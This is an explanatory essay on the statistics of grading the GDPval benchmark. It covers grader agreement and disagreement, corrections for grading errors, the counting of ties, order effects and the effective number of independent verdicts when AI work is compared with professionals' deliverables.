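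One advantage of asking graders to compare work instead of scoring it is that a consistently strict grader doesn't reduce agreement. A rater who takes a point off every consultation still ranks each pair in the same order, but lowers the intraclass correlation that Li and colleagues used, since it requires matching scores.

Using more than one grader helps too. If a single grader's intraclass correlation is $r$, the average of $k$ graders has a reliability of

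$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Li and colleagues report that using two audiologists instead of one raises reliability from 0.57 to 0.73. Chance-corrected agreement on GDPval's win-or-loss verdicts is close to an intraclass correlation, so a value of 0.3 to 0.4 for one grader would become roughly 0.6 to 0.7 for the average of three. Higher values mean that the average is more repeatable, not that it is more accurate.

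Because agreement depends on the quality gap between the AI and human work, GDPval's 70.8% can't be assumed to hold for newer models. It comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, which mostly lost to the human professionals. As an AI approaches parity, more comparisons should be close and agreement should fall. If the AI then pulls far ahead, agreement should rise again, even if the graders and their methods stay the same. Mazeika and colleagues likewise expect their 94.4% to drop as AI deliverables become more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Their evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes deciding whether to accept a deliverable.

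Agreement also depends on the question graders are answering. Yao's study also used reviewers who were familiar with biomedical research but weren't specialists. Their intraclass correlation was 0.45 on how risky a plan seemed and 0.03 on how well its steps fitted together. In the study of peer reviews, significance had by far the lowest raw agreement but a higher kappa than evidence, partly because the scientists had three possible answers and used them more evenly. When graders in a benchmark judge only which deliverable is better, they combine several questions like these, and they may agree on some much more than others.

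### Why graders disagree

An agreement percentage doesn't show whether graders disagreed because one of them was careless or because both had good reasons. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed record of such reasons. Cooper and colleagues rated critiques of arguments in philosophy, politics and AI safety on scales from 0 to 1. For one test, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. The causes of disagreement they found could easily arise in grading an audit workbook too, although the task differs from rating a philosophical critique.

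Some disagreements were slips. When raters differed on how correct a critique was, they had often just misjudged by eye what share of its claims were true, and they usually settled the matter quickly. Rechecking can fix some slips without any discussion. Before seeing anyone else's scores, Cooper rechecked most of the ratings, which reduced their average distance from the group's eventual consensus from 0.123 to 0.077. Cooper could also consult AI models' ratings but felt these helped much less than rechecking. A GDPval grader might similarly return to a workbook the next day and notice an unopened tab.

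Different readings of the text were among the most common causes of large gaps, and perhaps the hardest to resolve. Professional assignments can have the same problem. One auditor might read the sampling request as calling for 22 rows and another for 68, and each would mark down a workbook that followed the other reading. GDPval's graders rated about 89% of the public tasks as well specified and 8% as underspecified. However, a task can seem clear to every grader and still be ambiguous if each reads it differently. Discussion can reveal these differences, but clearer instructions would prevent the disagreement.

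Graders can also disagree because they want different things, even when they understand the task in the same way. Cooper and colleagues often disagreed about how much detail a critique needed before it counted as a refutation. In the audit example, one grader may care most that the sample leaves out Pakistan, while another thinks the messy columns would cause more trouble for the team. Discussion may not settle this, because both can be right about their own workplaces. Forcing them to agree would hide a difference between the people who might use the workbook.

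Finally, the two deliverables may be about equally good. A grader who has to rank them will then choose based on a minor difference, and might choose differently the next day. When Cooper and colleagues discussed gaps of less than 0.3 in the middle of the scale, they occasionally found no concrete reason for them. More discussion wouldn't help much in such cases, and a tie may be the most accurate verdict.

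After the meetings, the vast majority of the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less. The raters largely agreed on a critique's strength even when they held opposite views about its conclusion. Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. Another was about how convincing a thought experiment was, and the third was about whether the original argument had already taken the objection into account.

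The convergence is encouraging, but it isn't independent evidence that the final ratings were right, because people who spend hours talking may adopt each other's mistakes or give way to whoever argues best. Cooper and colleagues tried to limit this by telling raters not to change a score just because others disagreed, and they kept every original rating. Discussion also tends to start with visible disagreements, so Graders B and C, who both overlooked the reversed columns in the audit workbook, would have had no disagreement about them to discuss.

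GDPval's published procedure includes no step for graders to discuss their disagreements, but the graders did write down their reasons, which OpenAI could use to sort the disagreements by cause. If only one grader mentions a country missing from the work, the other may have overlooked it. If both mention it and still choose different winners, they probably have different priorities, and asking them to check more carefully won't make them agree.

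## How grading errors pull win rates toward 50 percent

When one side is better most of the time, random grading errors move the win rate toward 50% on average. Suppose an AI's workbook is truly better in 20 of 100 pairs, and graders pick the wrong workbook 10% of the time, whichever side is better. The AI loses 2 of its 20 wins and gains 8 of the human professionals' 80, so it finishes with 26. An AI that is truly better in 80 pairs loses 8 wins and gains 2, so it finishes with 74.

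Let $p$ be the share of pairs in which the AI's work is truly better, and $e$ the probability that a verdict is wrong. Leaving ties aside, the AI wins a comparison if its work is better and the grader is right, or if its work is worse and the grader is wrong. The observed win rate $w$ is therefore

$$w = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p$$

An error rate of $e$ multiplies the distance between a system's win rate and 50% by $1-2e$, so a 10% error rate shrinks it by a fifth. Systems below 50% look better than they are, those above 50% look worse, and only a system at 50% keeps its true win rate. The gap between any two systems shrinks by the same factor, which makes progress from one model to the next look slower.

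### Estimating the error rate from agreement

Nobody has published the right answers for GDPval's pairs, so the error rate has to come from somewhere else. One source is the graders' agreement. If graders err independently, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

GDPval's 70.8% agreement gives an $e$ of about 0.18. The equation has another solution, 0.82, because graders who are wrong 82% of the time agree with each other as often as graders who are right 82% of the time. The agreement rate can't rule out the second solution, but experienced professionals are unlikely to pick the worse deliverable that often.

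Solving the win-rate formula for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{w - e}{1 - 2e}$$

GPT-5's observed 39% then corresponds to a true share of about 33%. The best model in Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster reached roughly 74%, which becomes about 87%, though this correction is rougher because the 74% counts ties as wins. Correcting both figures widens the gap between the two models from the published 35 points to 54.

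The 18% error rate may be an underestimate, because when graders make the same mistake, it counts as agreement. For example, graders B and C both overlooked the reversed columns.

### Why the error rate can't be the same for every pair

If graders were wrong 18% of the time on every pair, an AI that did worse work on every task would still win 18% of comparisons. GPT-4o won only 12.5%. Correcting for an 18% error rate would make its true win rate −8%, which is impossible, so graders must have been wrong about GPT-4o's work at most 12.5% of the time.

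A fixed error rate should also cap win rates at 82%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports higher GDPval scores, 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4. These scores count ties as wins, so they are weaker evidence against a fixed error rate than GPT-4o's score is.

The most likely explanation is that graders make fewer mistakes when one deliverable is much better. That would also help explain why Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest models. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) makes a similar assumption when simulating people who rank items by how biased they are. It replaces the fixed 10% error rate of earlier simulations with one that rises as two items get closer in bias.

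A simple version of this idea assumes that each grader perceives the true gap in quality plus some random amount. If the gaps and the random amounts both follow bell curves, the observed win rate is

$$w = \Phi\left(\sqrt{r}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $r$ is the share of the variation in perceived gaps that comes from real differences between deliverables. An $r$ of about 0.61 reproduces GDPval's 70.8% agreement for a system at parity. The table applies both models to published GDPval results.

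| System | Published rate | True share, fixed error rate | True share, errors depend on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | −8% | 7% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 18% | 24% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 27% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 33% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (with ties) | 47.6% | 46% | 47% |
| Best model on the poster (with ties) | 74% | 87% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 (with ties) | 84.9% | 104% | 91% |

The gap-based model has no floor or ceiling, and its corrections are smaller, even though it implies a slightly higher average error rate near parity, about 22%. Most of those errors fall on close pairs, where the true winners split more evenly between AI and human, so more of the errors cancel out. The model also predicts that the same graders would agree about 86% of the time on GPT-4o, which fits the pattern in GDPval.

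Nobody has checked whether quality gaps in GDPval follow a bell curve, so the last column is an illustration too. As long as the errors don't favor either side, GPT-5's true share is below 39% and the poster model's is above 74% under both error models. The two estimates differ by 3 points for GPT-5 and 7 points for the poster model.

### Checking the model against GPT-5's losses

OpenAI's follow-up on GPT-5's losses offers a partial check on the fixed-error model. Under that model, GPT-5's work was truly better in 33 of every 100 comparisons, but it won 39. By the same model, about 12 of those 39 wins (three in ten) were grading errors, compared with about 6 of its 61 losses (one in ten).

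Suppose a new grader with the same error rate looks at the 61 losses. The new grader would mistakenly prefer the AI's work in about 10 of the 55 deserved losses and correctly prefer it in about 5 of the 6 undeserved ones. That makes 15 of 61, or 24%, close to the 23% in OpenAI's follow-up.

Despite this match, the follow-up can't show how many of the original graders were wrong. The earlier calculation gave the same 24% using only GPT-5's win rate and the graders' agreement rate, so it would hold even if no grader made a mistake and experts simply had different preferences. The gap-based model gives a similar figure, 23%.

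The new experts also classified losses rather than ranking deliverables. They could call a loss catastrophic, bad, or acceptable but subpar, or say that they disagreed with the original grader and thought the AI's work was better. Having to contradict a colleague openly may have discouraged some of them from choosing the AI. But they couldn't call the two deliverables equal, so some near-ties may have counted in the AI's favor. It's unclear which effect was larger.

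Graders rated the AI's work bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time. Nearly half the ratings were acceptable but subpar, meaning the AI's deliverable was usable but the human's was stronger. Some of those pairs were probably close, and under the gap-based model, most grading errors occur in close pairs.

### Averages and majority votes

Collecting more verdicts makes a win rate more precise but doesn't reduce the pull toward 50%, so it can make readers more confident in an inaccurate number. If OpenAI had collected one verdict for GPT-5 on each of the 220 public tasks, the 95% confidence interval around 39% would be about 6.4 points either way. With 1,980 verdicts, it would be 2.1 points if the verdicts were independent, but the real interval is wider because verdicts on the same task are related. The 6.4-point interval just includes 33%, the true share according to the fixed-error model,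 while the 2.1-point interval excludes it.

Taking a majority vote on each pair does reduce the pull. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two graders are wrong:

$$e_3 = 3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

With an $e$ of 0.18, the majority of three graders is wrong about 8% of the time. GPT-5's expected win rate would fall from 39% to about 36% with three graders per pair, and to about 34% with five. OpenAI could calculate the three-grader win rate from its existing data, since three people judged each output.

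Averaging keeps the minority votes that a majority vote discards. *DiRAFT* (2026), a study of synthetic financial transcripts, is unusually explicit about how it counted votes. Two people judged each of its 100 pairs, and when they picked opposite winners, the researchers kept both votes instead of recording a tie. They note that the resulting percentage is not the share of pairs won unanimously. They also grouped the two judgments of each pair when calculating confidence intervals, so that the 200 judgments weren't treated as independent.

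Majority votes help least on close pairs. If each grader has a 40% chance of picking the wrong deliverable, a majority of three graders still picks the wrong one 35% of the time.

### Published corrections and their risks

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. A test that sometimes flags healthy people makes a rare disease look more common than it is, much as random grading errors make a weak AI look better than it is.

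Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to automated graders that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Their version allows a different error rate in each direction:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In this formula, $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers the grader accepts, $q_1$ is the probability of accepting a correct answer, and $q_0$ is the probability of rejecting an incorrect one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator. If $q_0$ and $q_1$ both equal $1-e$, the formula becomes the correction used above for GDPval.

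When grading errors are more common in one direction, they pull scores toward a point other than 50%. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the grader accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. These errors pull scores toward 75%, so a system that is right 60% of the time scores above 60%.

The harder problem for GDPval is estimating $q_0$ and $q_1$. Lee and colleagues do this by comparing the automated grader's verdicts with human ones on a sample of answers. In one of their examples, it takes about 200 human-checked answers to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points. They treat the human verdicts as the truth, and assume that people either agree or have a set procedure for settling disagreements. When the graders being tested are people, researchers need another standard, such as the verdicts of a panel with much more time, or deliverables with known mistakes.

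For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked the maintainers of software projects whether they would accept code written by AI. The maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore uses 68% as the baseline and reports every AI score as a percentage of it, so an AI whose changes win approval 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

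Dividing by 68% amounts to using Lee's formula with $q_1$ at 0.68 and $q_0$ at 1. It corrects for maintainers who reject good code but assumes they never accept bad code. If they sometimes do, the adjusted scores of weak systems are too high. METR's method would also be hard to copy for GDPval, because a professional's deliverable there has no such past decision to compare against.

Correcting a win rate for grading errors can make it less accurate. Dividing by $1-2e$ magnifies sampling error, so with GDPval's numbers, an uncertainty of 2.1 points becomes 3.3 points even if $e$ is known exactly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner showing that a corrected figure can have a larger average squared error than the raw one.

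Fiedler is more concerned about using one set of error rates for several systems. The study measures a grader's accuracy as $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. In one set of simulations, the grader's $J$ was 0.3 for one AI model's outputs and up to 0.6 for the other's. When $J$ differed most, applying the same correction to both models gave a worse estimate of the gap between them than applying no correction.

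The same thing happened with real exam questions. On biology questions, one automated grader had a $J$ of 0.38 for answers by the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Fiedler found that a shared correction could put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

Using a single error rate for every model on GDPval is the kind of shortcut Fiedler warns about. OpenAI has charted agreement for each model, which would allow a separate correction for each. But agreement alone doesn't show whether errors were equally common in both directions. For now, publishing the raw win rate with a corrected range beside it makes more sense than replacing it with a corrected figure.

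### When disagreement is part of the answer

All these corrections assume that one deliverable in each pair is really better and that anyone who chose the other made a mistake. This assumption is reasonable for the arithmetic in an audit workbook, but much less so for the look of a golf club manual.

The win rate can instead mean the chance that a randomly chosen expert prefers the AI's work on a randomly chosen task. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on automated graders, similarly defines the true preference for a pair as the average over everyone who might judge it. Under this definition, the average of a random sample of verdicts is unbiased, so GPT-5's 39% needs no correction. More verdicts would only make the estimate more precise.

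The two readings can fit the same data. If graders never made mistakes, and 82% of experts preferred GPT-5's work in a third of the pairs and 18% preferred it in the other two thirds, the win rate and the agreement rate would be the same as under the fixed-error model. The 39% would then be the chance that a random expert prefers GPT-5's work, and the 33% would be the share of tasks on which most experts prefer it. Either number could be useful, depending on the decision.

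The GDPval paper uses win rates in both ways. Patwardhan and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables "outperformed or matched" the human ones in just under half the tasks. This is a claim about tasks, so its accuracy depends on whether individual verdicts were right. Correcting for grading errors barely changes Claude's figure because it was close to parity, but a similar claim about the model that scored 74% could be off by 6 to 13 points.

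The paper also estimates how much time AI could save a professional who reviews an AI draft and redoes the work if the draft isn't good enough. It uses the win rate as the chance that the professional keeps the draft, and finds that GPT-5 would make the work 12% faster. The raw win rate is the right one for this estimate, because a professional who keeps a bad draft by mistake still saves the time. The corrected 33% would understate the gain, at about 5%. The harm from keeping a bad draft comes later, and Patwardhan and colleagues say their estimate leaves out the harm from catastrophic errors.

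Researchers who study human labeling have argued for years about how to treat disagreement between labelers. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in the survey *Beyond Consensus*, write that measures that assume a single correct label are a problem for subjective or ambiguous tasks. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions, which researchers should fix, from disagreement caused by people's own beliefs and experience, which they should record. *NUTMEG* (2025) uses a statistical model to reduce the influence of careless labelers while keeping systematic differences between groups of people. GDPval probably needs a similar way to separate grading errors from real differences in judgment.

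OpenAI can't tell from single verdicts how much of its graders' disagreement is error and how much is taste. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that one-off choices between two options reveal only the average preference. An even split looks the same whether every expert is wavering, half firmly prefer each side, or all consider the two equal and pick one because they have to.

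Having graders judge the same pairs again would help reveal how much of their disagreement comes from lasting differences between them. Saravanan and colleagues show that subtracting how often one person contradicts their own earlier verdict from how often two people disagree measures these differences. Two GDPval graders disagree about 29% of the time. If graders reversed themselves 10% of the time when they judged the same pair again a month later, about two thirds of the disagreement would come from lasting differences, but none of it would if they reversed themselves 29% of the time.

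A lasting disagreement isn't always a matter of taste, because an auditor who never recalculates columns will make the same mistake a month later. Saravanan and colleagues are careful not to claim that every persistent disagreement reflects a legitimate difference of opinion. The test would still put an upper limit on how much disagreement is due to taste. The GDPval paper reports no repeat verdicts by the same grader.

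If disagreement among graders is part of the result, the choice of graders also matters. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalyzed a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged every pair of AI answers. The two experts gave different judgments 50.1% of the time. Even when the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of pairs.

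Most of these reversals canceled out in the totals. Switching from experts to crowdworkers typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 points and left the ranking of the six models unchanged. But Jha estimates that in a ranking of ten models spread evenly over the same range, the switch would change at least one model's place 86% of the time. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 are 1.9 points apart on GDPval, so a different group of experts could plausibly reverse their order, even if nobody in either group made a mistake.

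## Ties, presentation order and the win-or-tie figure

Most of the calculations so far leave out ties. But GDPval's graders can rate two deliverables as equal, and how those ties are counted can change a headline figure more than grading errors do.

### What a tie can mean

A grader may call two audit workbooks equal because both have the same sample and the same figures. The grader may also think that one workbook's sounder sample balances out the other's clearer columns, run out of time before finding the difference, or decide that both workbooks are unusable. The AI has clearly done the same job as the professional only in the first case.

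Votes on chatbots suggest that ties often depend more on the question than on the chatbots being compared. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer or a tie. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of these votes, in which 30–40% were ties. They had an AI model rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two chatbots in the rankings had almost no effect on the likelihood of a tie.

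Experts who take longer show a similar pattern. In *StudentBench*, a test of AI tutoring for the GRE, a graduate school admission exam, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) had 51 experienced tutors compare pairs of AI-written lesson plans on eight questions. The published totals imply that the tutors called 17.5% of pairs equal on whether the practice problems and answer keys were correct, where both plans can be fully right, but only 3.6% on how well the plan divided the student's time.

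A high tie rate on GDPval could mean that many tasks were easy enough for both the AI and the human experts to do well, rather than that the AI had caught up on the hard ones.

### Four scores from the same verdicts

Suppose graders compare 100 pairs of workbooks. The AI wins 30, the human wins 40, and the graders call 30 equal.

| Scoring rule | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 30% | 40% |
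| Ties count as half | 45% | 55% |
| Decided pairs only | 43% | 57% |
| Win-or-tie | 60% | 70% |

From the same comparisons, a press release could truthfully report either that the AI matched or beat professionals 60% of the time or that professionals matched or beat the AI 70% of the time. The figures add up to 130% because each tie counts for both sides.

This means that 50% isn't the neutral point of the win-or-tie figure. If a grader calls a share $t$ of pairs equal and picks a winner at random in the rest, the AI's expected score is

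$$t + \frac{1-t}{2} = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

With 30% ties, random verdicts would give the AI 65%, so its 60% is a losing score.

The win-or-tie figure usefully shows how often a client would be no worse off with the AI's version. It equals 100% minus the share of comparisons that the human wins outright. It is a mistake to treat 50% on this scale as parity.

### GDPval's 47.6%

Patwardhan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. The human therefore won the other 52.4% outright, so Claude won fewer than the human whatever the tie rate. The more ties there were, the larger the gap.

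| If ties were | Claude's outright wins | Ties as half | Decided pairs only | Win-or-tie at parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6% | 47.6% | 47.6% | 50% |
| 5% | 42.6% | 45.1% | 44.8% | 52.5% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 42.6% | 41.8% | 55% |
| 20% | 27.6% | 37.6% | 34.5% | 60% |

The earlier correction for grading errors barely moved Claude's score because 47.6% is close to 50%. This reasoning holds only if ties were rare. OpenAI's 2025 preprint wrongly described the same 47.6% as "just over half the tasks", which the conference version changed to "just under half".

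The conference poster says that several newer models are above "the 50% parity line" and gives the best one roughly 74%, counting wins and ties. The best model is safely ahead, since humans won only about 26% of its comparisons and ties would have to make up nearly half of the total for it to have won fewer. A model just above the line might have lost more often than it won. For example, a model that scored 53% with 10% ties won 43 comparisons out of 100 and lost 47.

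Readers can avoid the problem when they have both the win rate and the wins-plus-ties rate, because the difference between them is the tie rate. According to Epoch AI, the public GDPval leaderboard reports both figures.

### When the tie rule changes the ranking

In a 2010 machine translation contest, annotators ranked five translations of a sentence at a time, with ties allowed. The official score was how often a system did better than or as well as another. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, noticed that the order of two English-to-Czech systems depended on whether ties counted. CU-Bojar led PC-Trans by 65.6% to 62.1% on the official score but trailed it by 45.0% to 49.4% on outright wins.

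CU-Bojar tied in about 21% of its comparisons and PC-Trans in 13%, perhaps because PC-Trans's translations were less like the other systems'. Bojar and colleagues recommended leaving ties out and dividing wins by wins plus losses. Calculated that way from the published figures, the two systems' scores are 56.7% and 56.6%, so nearly all of both leads came from how ties were counted. According to the reference site Machine Translate, the 2012 contest ranked systems by outright wins, although Bojar and colleagues had warned that this favors systems with few ties.

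OpenAI's recent GDPval scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 count ties as well as wins, so GPT-5.4 may have won more comparisons outright than GPT-5.5.

### Statistical models of ties

The standard model for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each competitor a strength $\pi$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

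This leaves no room for ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes how earlier work on Chatbot Arena counted a tie as half a win for each side. In the workbook example, that method makes the AI 45/55, or 0.82, times as strong as the human. Dropping the ties instead gives 30/40, or 0.75.

Two older extensions model the ties directly. Rao and Kupper's, from 1967, assumes that graders name a winner only when the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold:

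$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \nu\pi_j}$$

Here $\nu$ is at least 1 and grows with the threshold, and ties make up whatever probability remains after wins and losses. Davidson's, from 1970, makes the chance of a tie depend on $r$, the ratio of the two strengths, with $\nu$ again setting how common ties are:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{\sqrt{r} + 1/\sqrt{r} + \nu}$$

With Davidson's model, the AI's relative strength in the example is 0.75, the same as when ties are dropped. With Rao and Kupper's, it is 0.80. If the graders had been forced to pick a winner every time, Davidson's model predicts that the AI would have won 42.9% of the time, and Rao and Kupper's predicts 44.5%. The choice of model matters much less than whether to count ties as wins.

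Both models assume that ties become more common as competitors get closer in strength, a pattern that Tang and colleagues mostly did not find. Ameli and colleagues also found that using a single value of $\nu$ for all chatbots fitted the Chatbot Arena votes poorly, with errors above 10% for ties. Letting $\nu$ vary between pairs of chatbots reduced those errors about a hundredfold. A benchmark covering 44 occupations would probably need $\nu$ to vary by occupation as well.

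### Should graders have to choose?

A benchmark can also remove the tie option. If graders who can't decide then choose at random, the AI in the example wins 45% of comparisons on average, the same as when ties count as half a win. The random choices add noise, so an equally precise result would take about 43% more comparisons.

Forced choice is more useful if graders who call a tie usually lean one way. If 20 of the 30 tied verdicts leaned towards the human, a forced choice would lower the AI's score to 40% and reveal a difference that the tie option hid. But graders with no preference may choose based on something irrelevant, such as which file they opened first. A scale with "slightly better" and "much better" on each side of a tie records weak preferences and still lets graders call a tie. Northcutt and colleagues used a five-level scale of this kind and gave strong preferences twice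 the weight of slight ones.

### The same argument in clinical trials

Heart researchers have a similar disagreement about ties. *Covariate Adjustment for the Win Odds* describes a method that compares every treated patient with every untreated one. The winner is whoever goes longer without dying of heart disease or, if neither dies in the period when researchers followed both, without going to the hospital for heart failure. If that doesn't settle it either, the pair is a tie. *Win Statistics in Observational Cancer Research* defines the two main summaries, where $w$, $l$ and $t$ are the shares of wins, losses and ties for the treatment:

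$$\text{win ratio} = \frac{w}{l} \qquad \text{win odds} = \frac{w + t/2}{l + t/2}$$

For the workbooks, the AI's win ratio is 0.75 and its win odds are 0.82, the same as the results from the two simple versions of Bradley–Terry.

The gap between the two can be much larger when most pairs are ties. For the IAMI trial, in which 88% of pairs were ties, *Win statistics applied to registry-based randomized clinical trials* reports a win ratio of 1.40 but win odds of only 1.04. Those numbers imply that the treatment won about 7% of pairs and lost about 5%. Both summaries had a p-value of 0.04, so they differ in the size of the benefit but not in the strength of the evidence. On a win-or-tie scale, the treatment would score about 95% and the control group about 93%, and either score alone would suggest great success.

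*Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* argues that ignoring ties exaggerates a treatment's effect and that win odds are usually better. Bojar and colleagues, who compared translation systems, preferred to ignore ties. Each position makes sense for its own data. Translation systems can tie because they are built alike, and such a tie reveals little about how good either one is. Ties between patients who had no serious event show that the treatment made no visible difference for most people. A tie between an AI's workbook and an auditor's is more like a tie between patients, since the client could use either workbook. Counting a tie as half a win is therefore a reasonable default for GDPval, as long as the numbers of wins, ties and losses are also available.

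### Which deliverable the grader sees first

Graders may favor the deliverable they open first, or the one they read last and remember best. Researchers have documented this position bias in AI judges. There is less evidence about professionals comparing long files, and the GDPval paper reports no test for position bias. Graders who spend over an hour moving back and forth between two workbooks may be less affected than people voting on short answers, but this is a guess.

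Presentation order would matter most in close pairs. Suppose in 12 of the 30 tied pairs, the grader picks whichever workbook came first instead of calling a tie.

| Order | AI wins | Ties | Human wins | AI score, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's workbook always first | 30 | 18 | 52 | 39% |
| AI's workbook always first | 42 | 18 | 40 | 51% |
| Each first in half the pairs | 36 | 18 | 46 | 45% |

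*Counterbalancing* means showing each side first equally often. In the last row, it restores the original 45%, because the order effect then helps each side as often as it hurts it. It doesn't restore the lost ties, so the win-or-tie figure still falls from 60% to 54%. If the researchers record the order, they can also measure the effect by comparing the two halves of the data, which differ here by 12 points. They couldn't detect the effect with a fixed order, however many verdicts they collected.

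Random assignment also balances the order on average, but small samples can come out lopsided. Northcutt and colleagues randomized which lesson plan each reviewer saw as A and which as B. They also varied which of two practice exam versions students took before tutoring and which after, so that a harder second exam wouldn't hide what students had learned. The two exam orders split 499 to 501 among the 1,000 verbal sessions with AI tutors, but 57 to 22 among the 79 with human tutors, so the researchers had to adjust for exam version when comparing the two groups.

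The order of the comparisons can matter as well as the order within each one. By the tenth comparison, a grader may be tired, or may have learned to recognize one model's work. An average manual may also look better right after a terrible one.

Patwardhan and colleagues write that "items were not randomized". The sentence is in an appendix on how OpenAI recruited and managed experts, including those who produced the human baselines, next to a remark that experts chose how many tasks to do per session. It probably refers to the order in which experts received tasks. If so, and if graders went through the tasks in the same order for every model, fatigue would affect the models about equally. If graders judged all of one model's work before starting the next, practice and fatigue could change the ranking. In the worst case, "items" includes the two deliverables being compared, and the human's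 always appeared in the same place. Nothing in the paper suggests this happened or rules it out.

### Why 1,980 verdicts are worth fewer

The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes that verdicts are independent. If ten graders each judge ten workbook pairs and one grader never recalculates a column, that grader's ten verdicts share the same weakness. People's judging habits do persist, as the translation contest showed. Annotators who ranked the same sentence twice agreed with themselves (average kappa 0.65) more than with each other (0.49).

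Verdicts on the same task are related too. For $n$ verdicts in groups of $m$, with a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the equivalent number of independent verdicts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

GDPval has nine verdicts per task for each model. If verdicts on the same task have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,980 verdicts are equivalent to 1,100 independent ones, and the margin of error around GPT-5's 39% is 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 if all the verdicts were independent. At a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 396, and the margin is 4.8 points. The margin would be wider still if the same people graded multiple tasks, but GDPval doesn't report how many different people gave the verdicts.

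Patwardhan and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the graders' 70.8% agreement by repeatedly redrawing grades for the same set of deliverables. The intervals therefore show how much the figure might change with different verdicts on the same work, but not with different tasks.

In StudentBench, 51 reviewers completed 2,028 reviews, about 40 each, and answered eight questions in every review. In the original analysis, which accounted for multiple reviews of plans for the same student, nine of 12 other AI tutors differed significantly from Claude Opus 5 in lesson planning. When Northcutt and colleagues also accounted for the same reviewer judging many plans, the number fell to eight. The scores didn't change, but the difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 with its reasoning turned off was no longer significant. The number of significant differences in the practice-problem ranking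 also fell from nine to eight.

The change was small, probably because 51 reviewers is a fairly large group. Only nine people taught the human sessions in each half of the exam, and some students took both halves, so shared tutors and students linked 102 of the 140 sessions to one another. Those 140 sessions provided only 1.59 *degrees of freedom*, roughly the number of independent pieces of information, for judging uncertainty in the comparison with AI tutoring. The main analysis allowed for this and still found AI and human tutoring equivalent. A simpler check, which grouped sessions by tutor but didn't adjust for students' starting scores, did not establish equivalence in either half.

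### One professional per task

GDPval also uses only one piece of human work per task. With seven models and nine verdicts for each, 63 verdicts per task depend on how well one person did that work.

Suppose the AI's workbook is better than those of four out of ten auditors who might have done the task, so it deserves a score of 40%. With accurate graders and a single human workbook, it gets either 0% or 100%, depending on which auditor OpenAI hired. If the same is true of every task, this luck alone creates a margin of error of about 6.5 points over 220 tasks. For one occupation, with five tasks, the margin is about 43 points, though the 45 verdicts per occupation make the result look much more reliable. A second human deliverable for each task would reduce the occupation's margin to about 30 points. More graders wouldn't reduce it, because the graders are already assumed to be accurate.

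A weak human deliverable distorts comparisons between AI models less, because it helps all of them. GDPval is therefore better for comparing models with each other than for comparing them with human professionals.

A single baseline also doesn't show how a second professional would have done. Since the person who wrote the task also wrote the baseline, another auditor might win fewer than half of the comparisons against it. The organizers of the translation contest entered a human translation as another system, partly to catch annotators who clicked at random. On average, it did at least as well as its competitor in 96% of comparisons. OpenAI could similarly mix a second professional's work in with the AI deliverables. If those professionals scored 55% on win-or-tie, 55% would be the target for an AI, and it would already account for ties and the task writer's advantage.

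### What a report should disclose

Most of what readers need takes little space to publish:

- wins, ties and losses for each model, in total and by occupation
- the exact answers graders could choose from, and whether "equal" also covered "both unusable" and "can't tell"
- how the researchers set the order of the two deliverables, and how often the first one won
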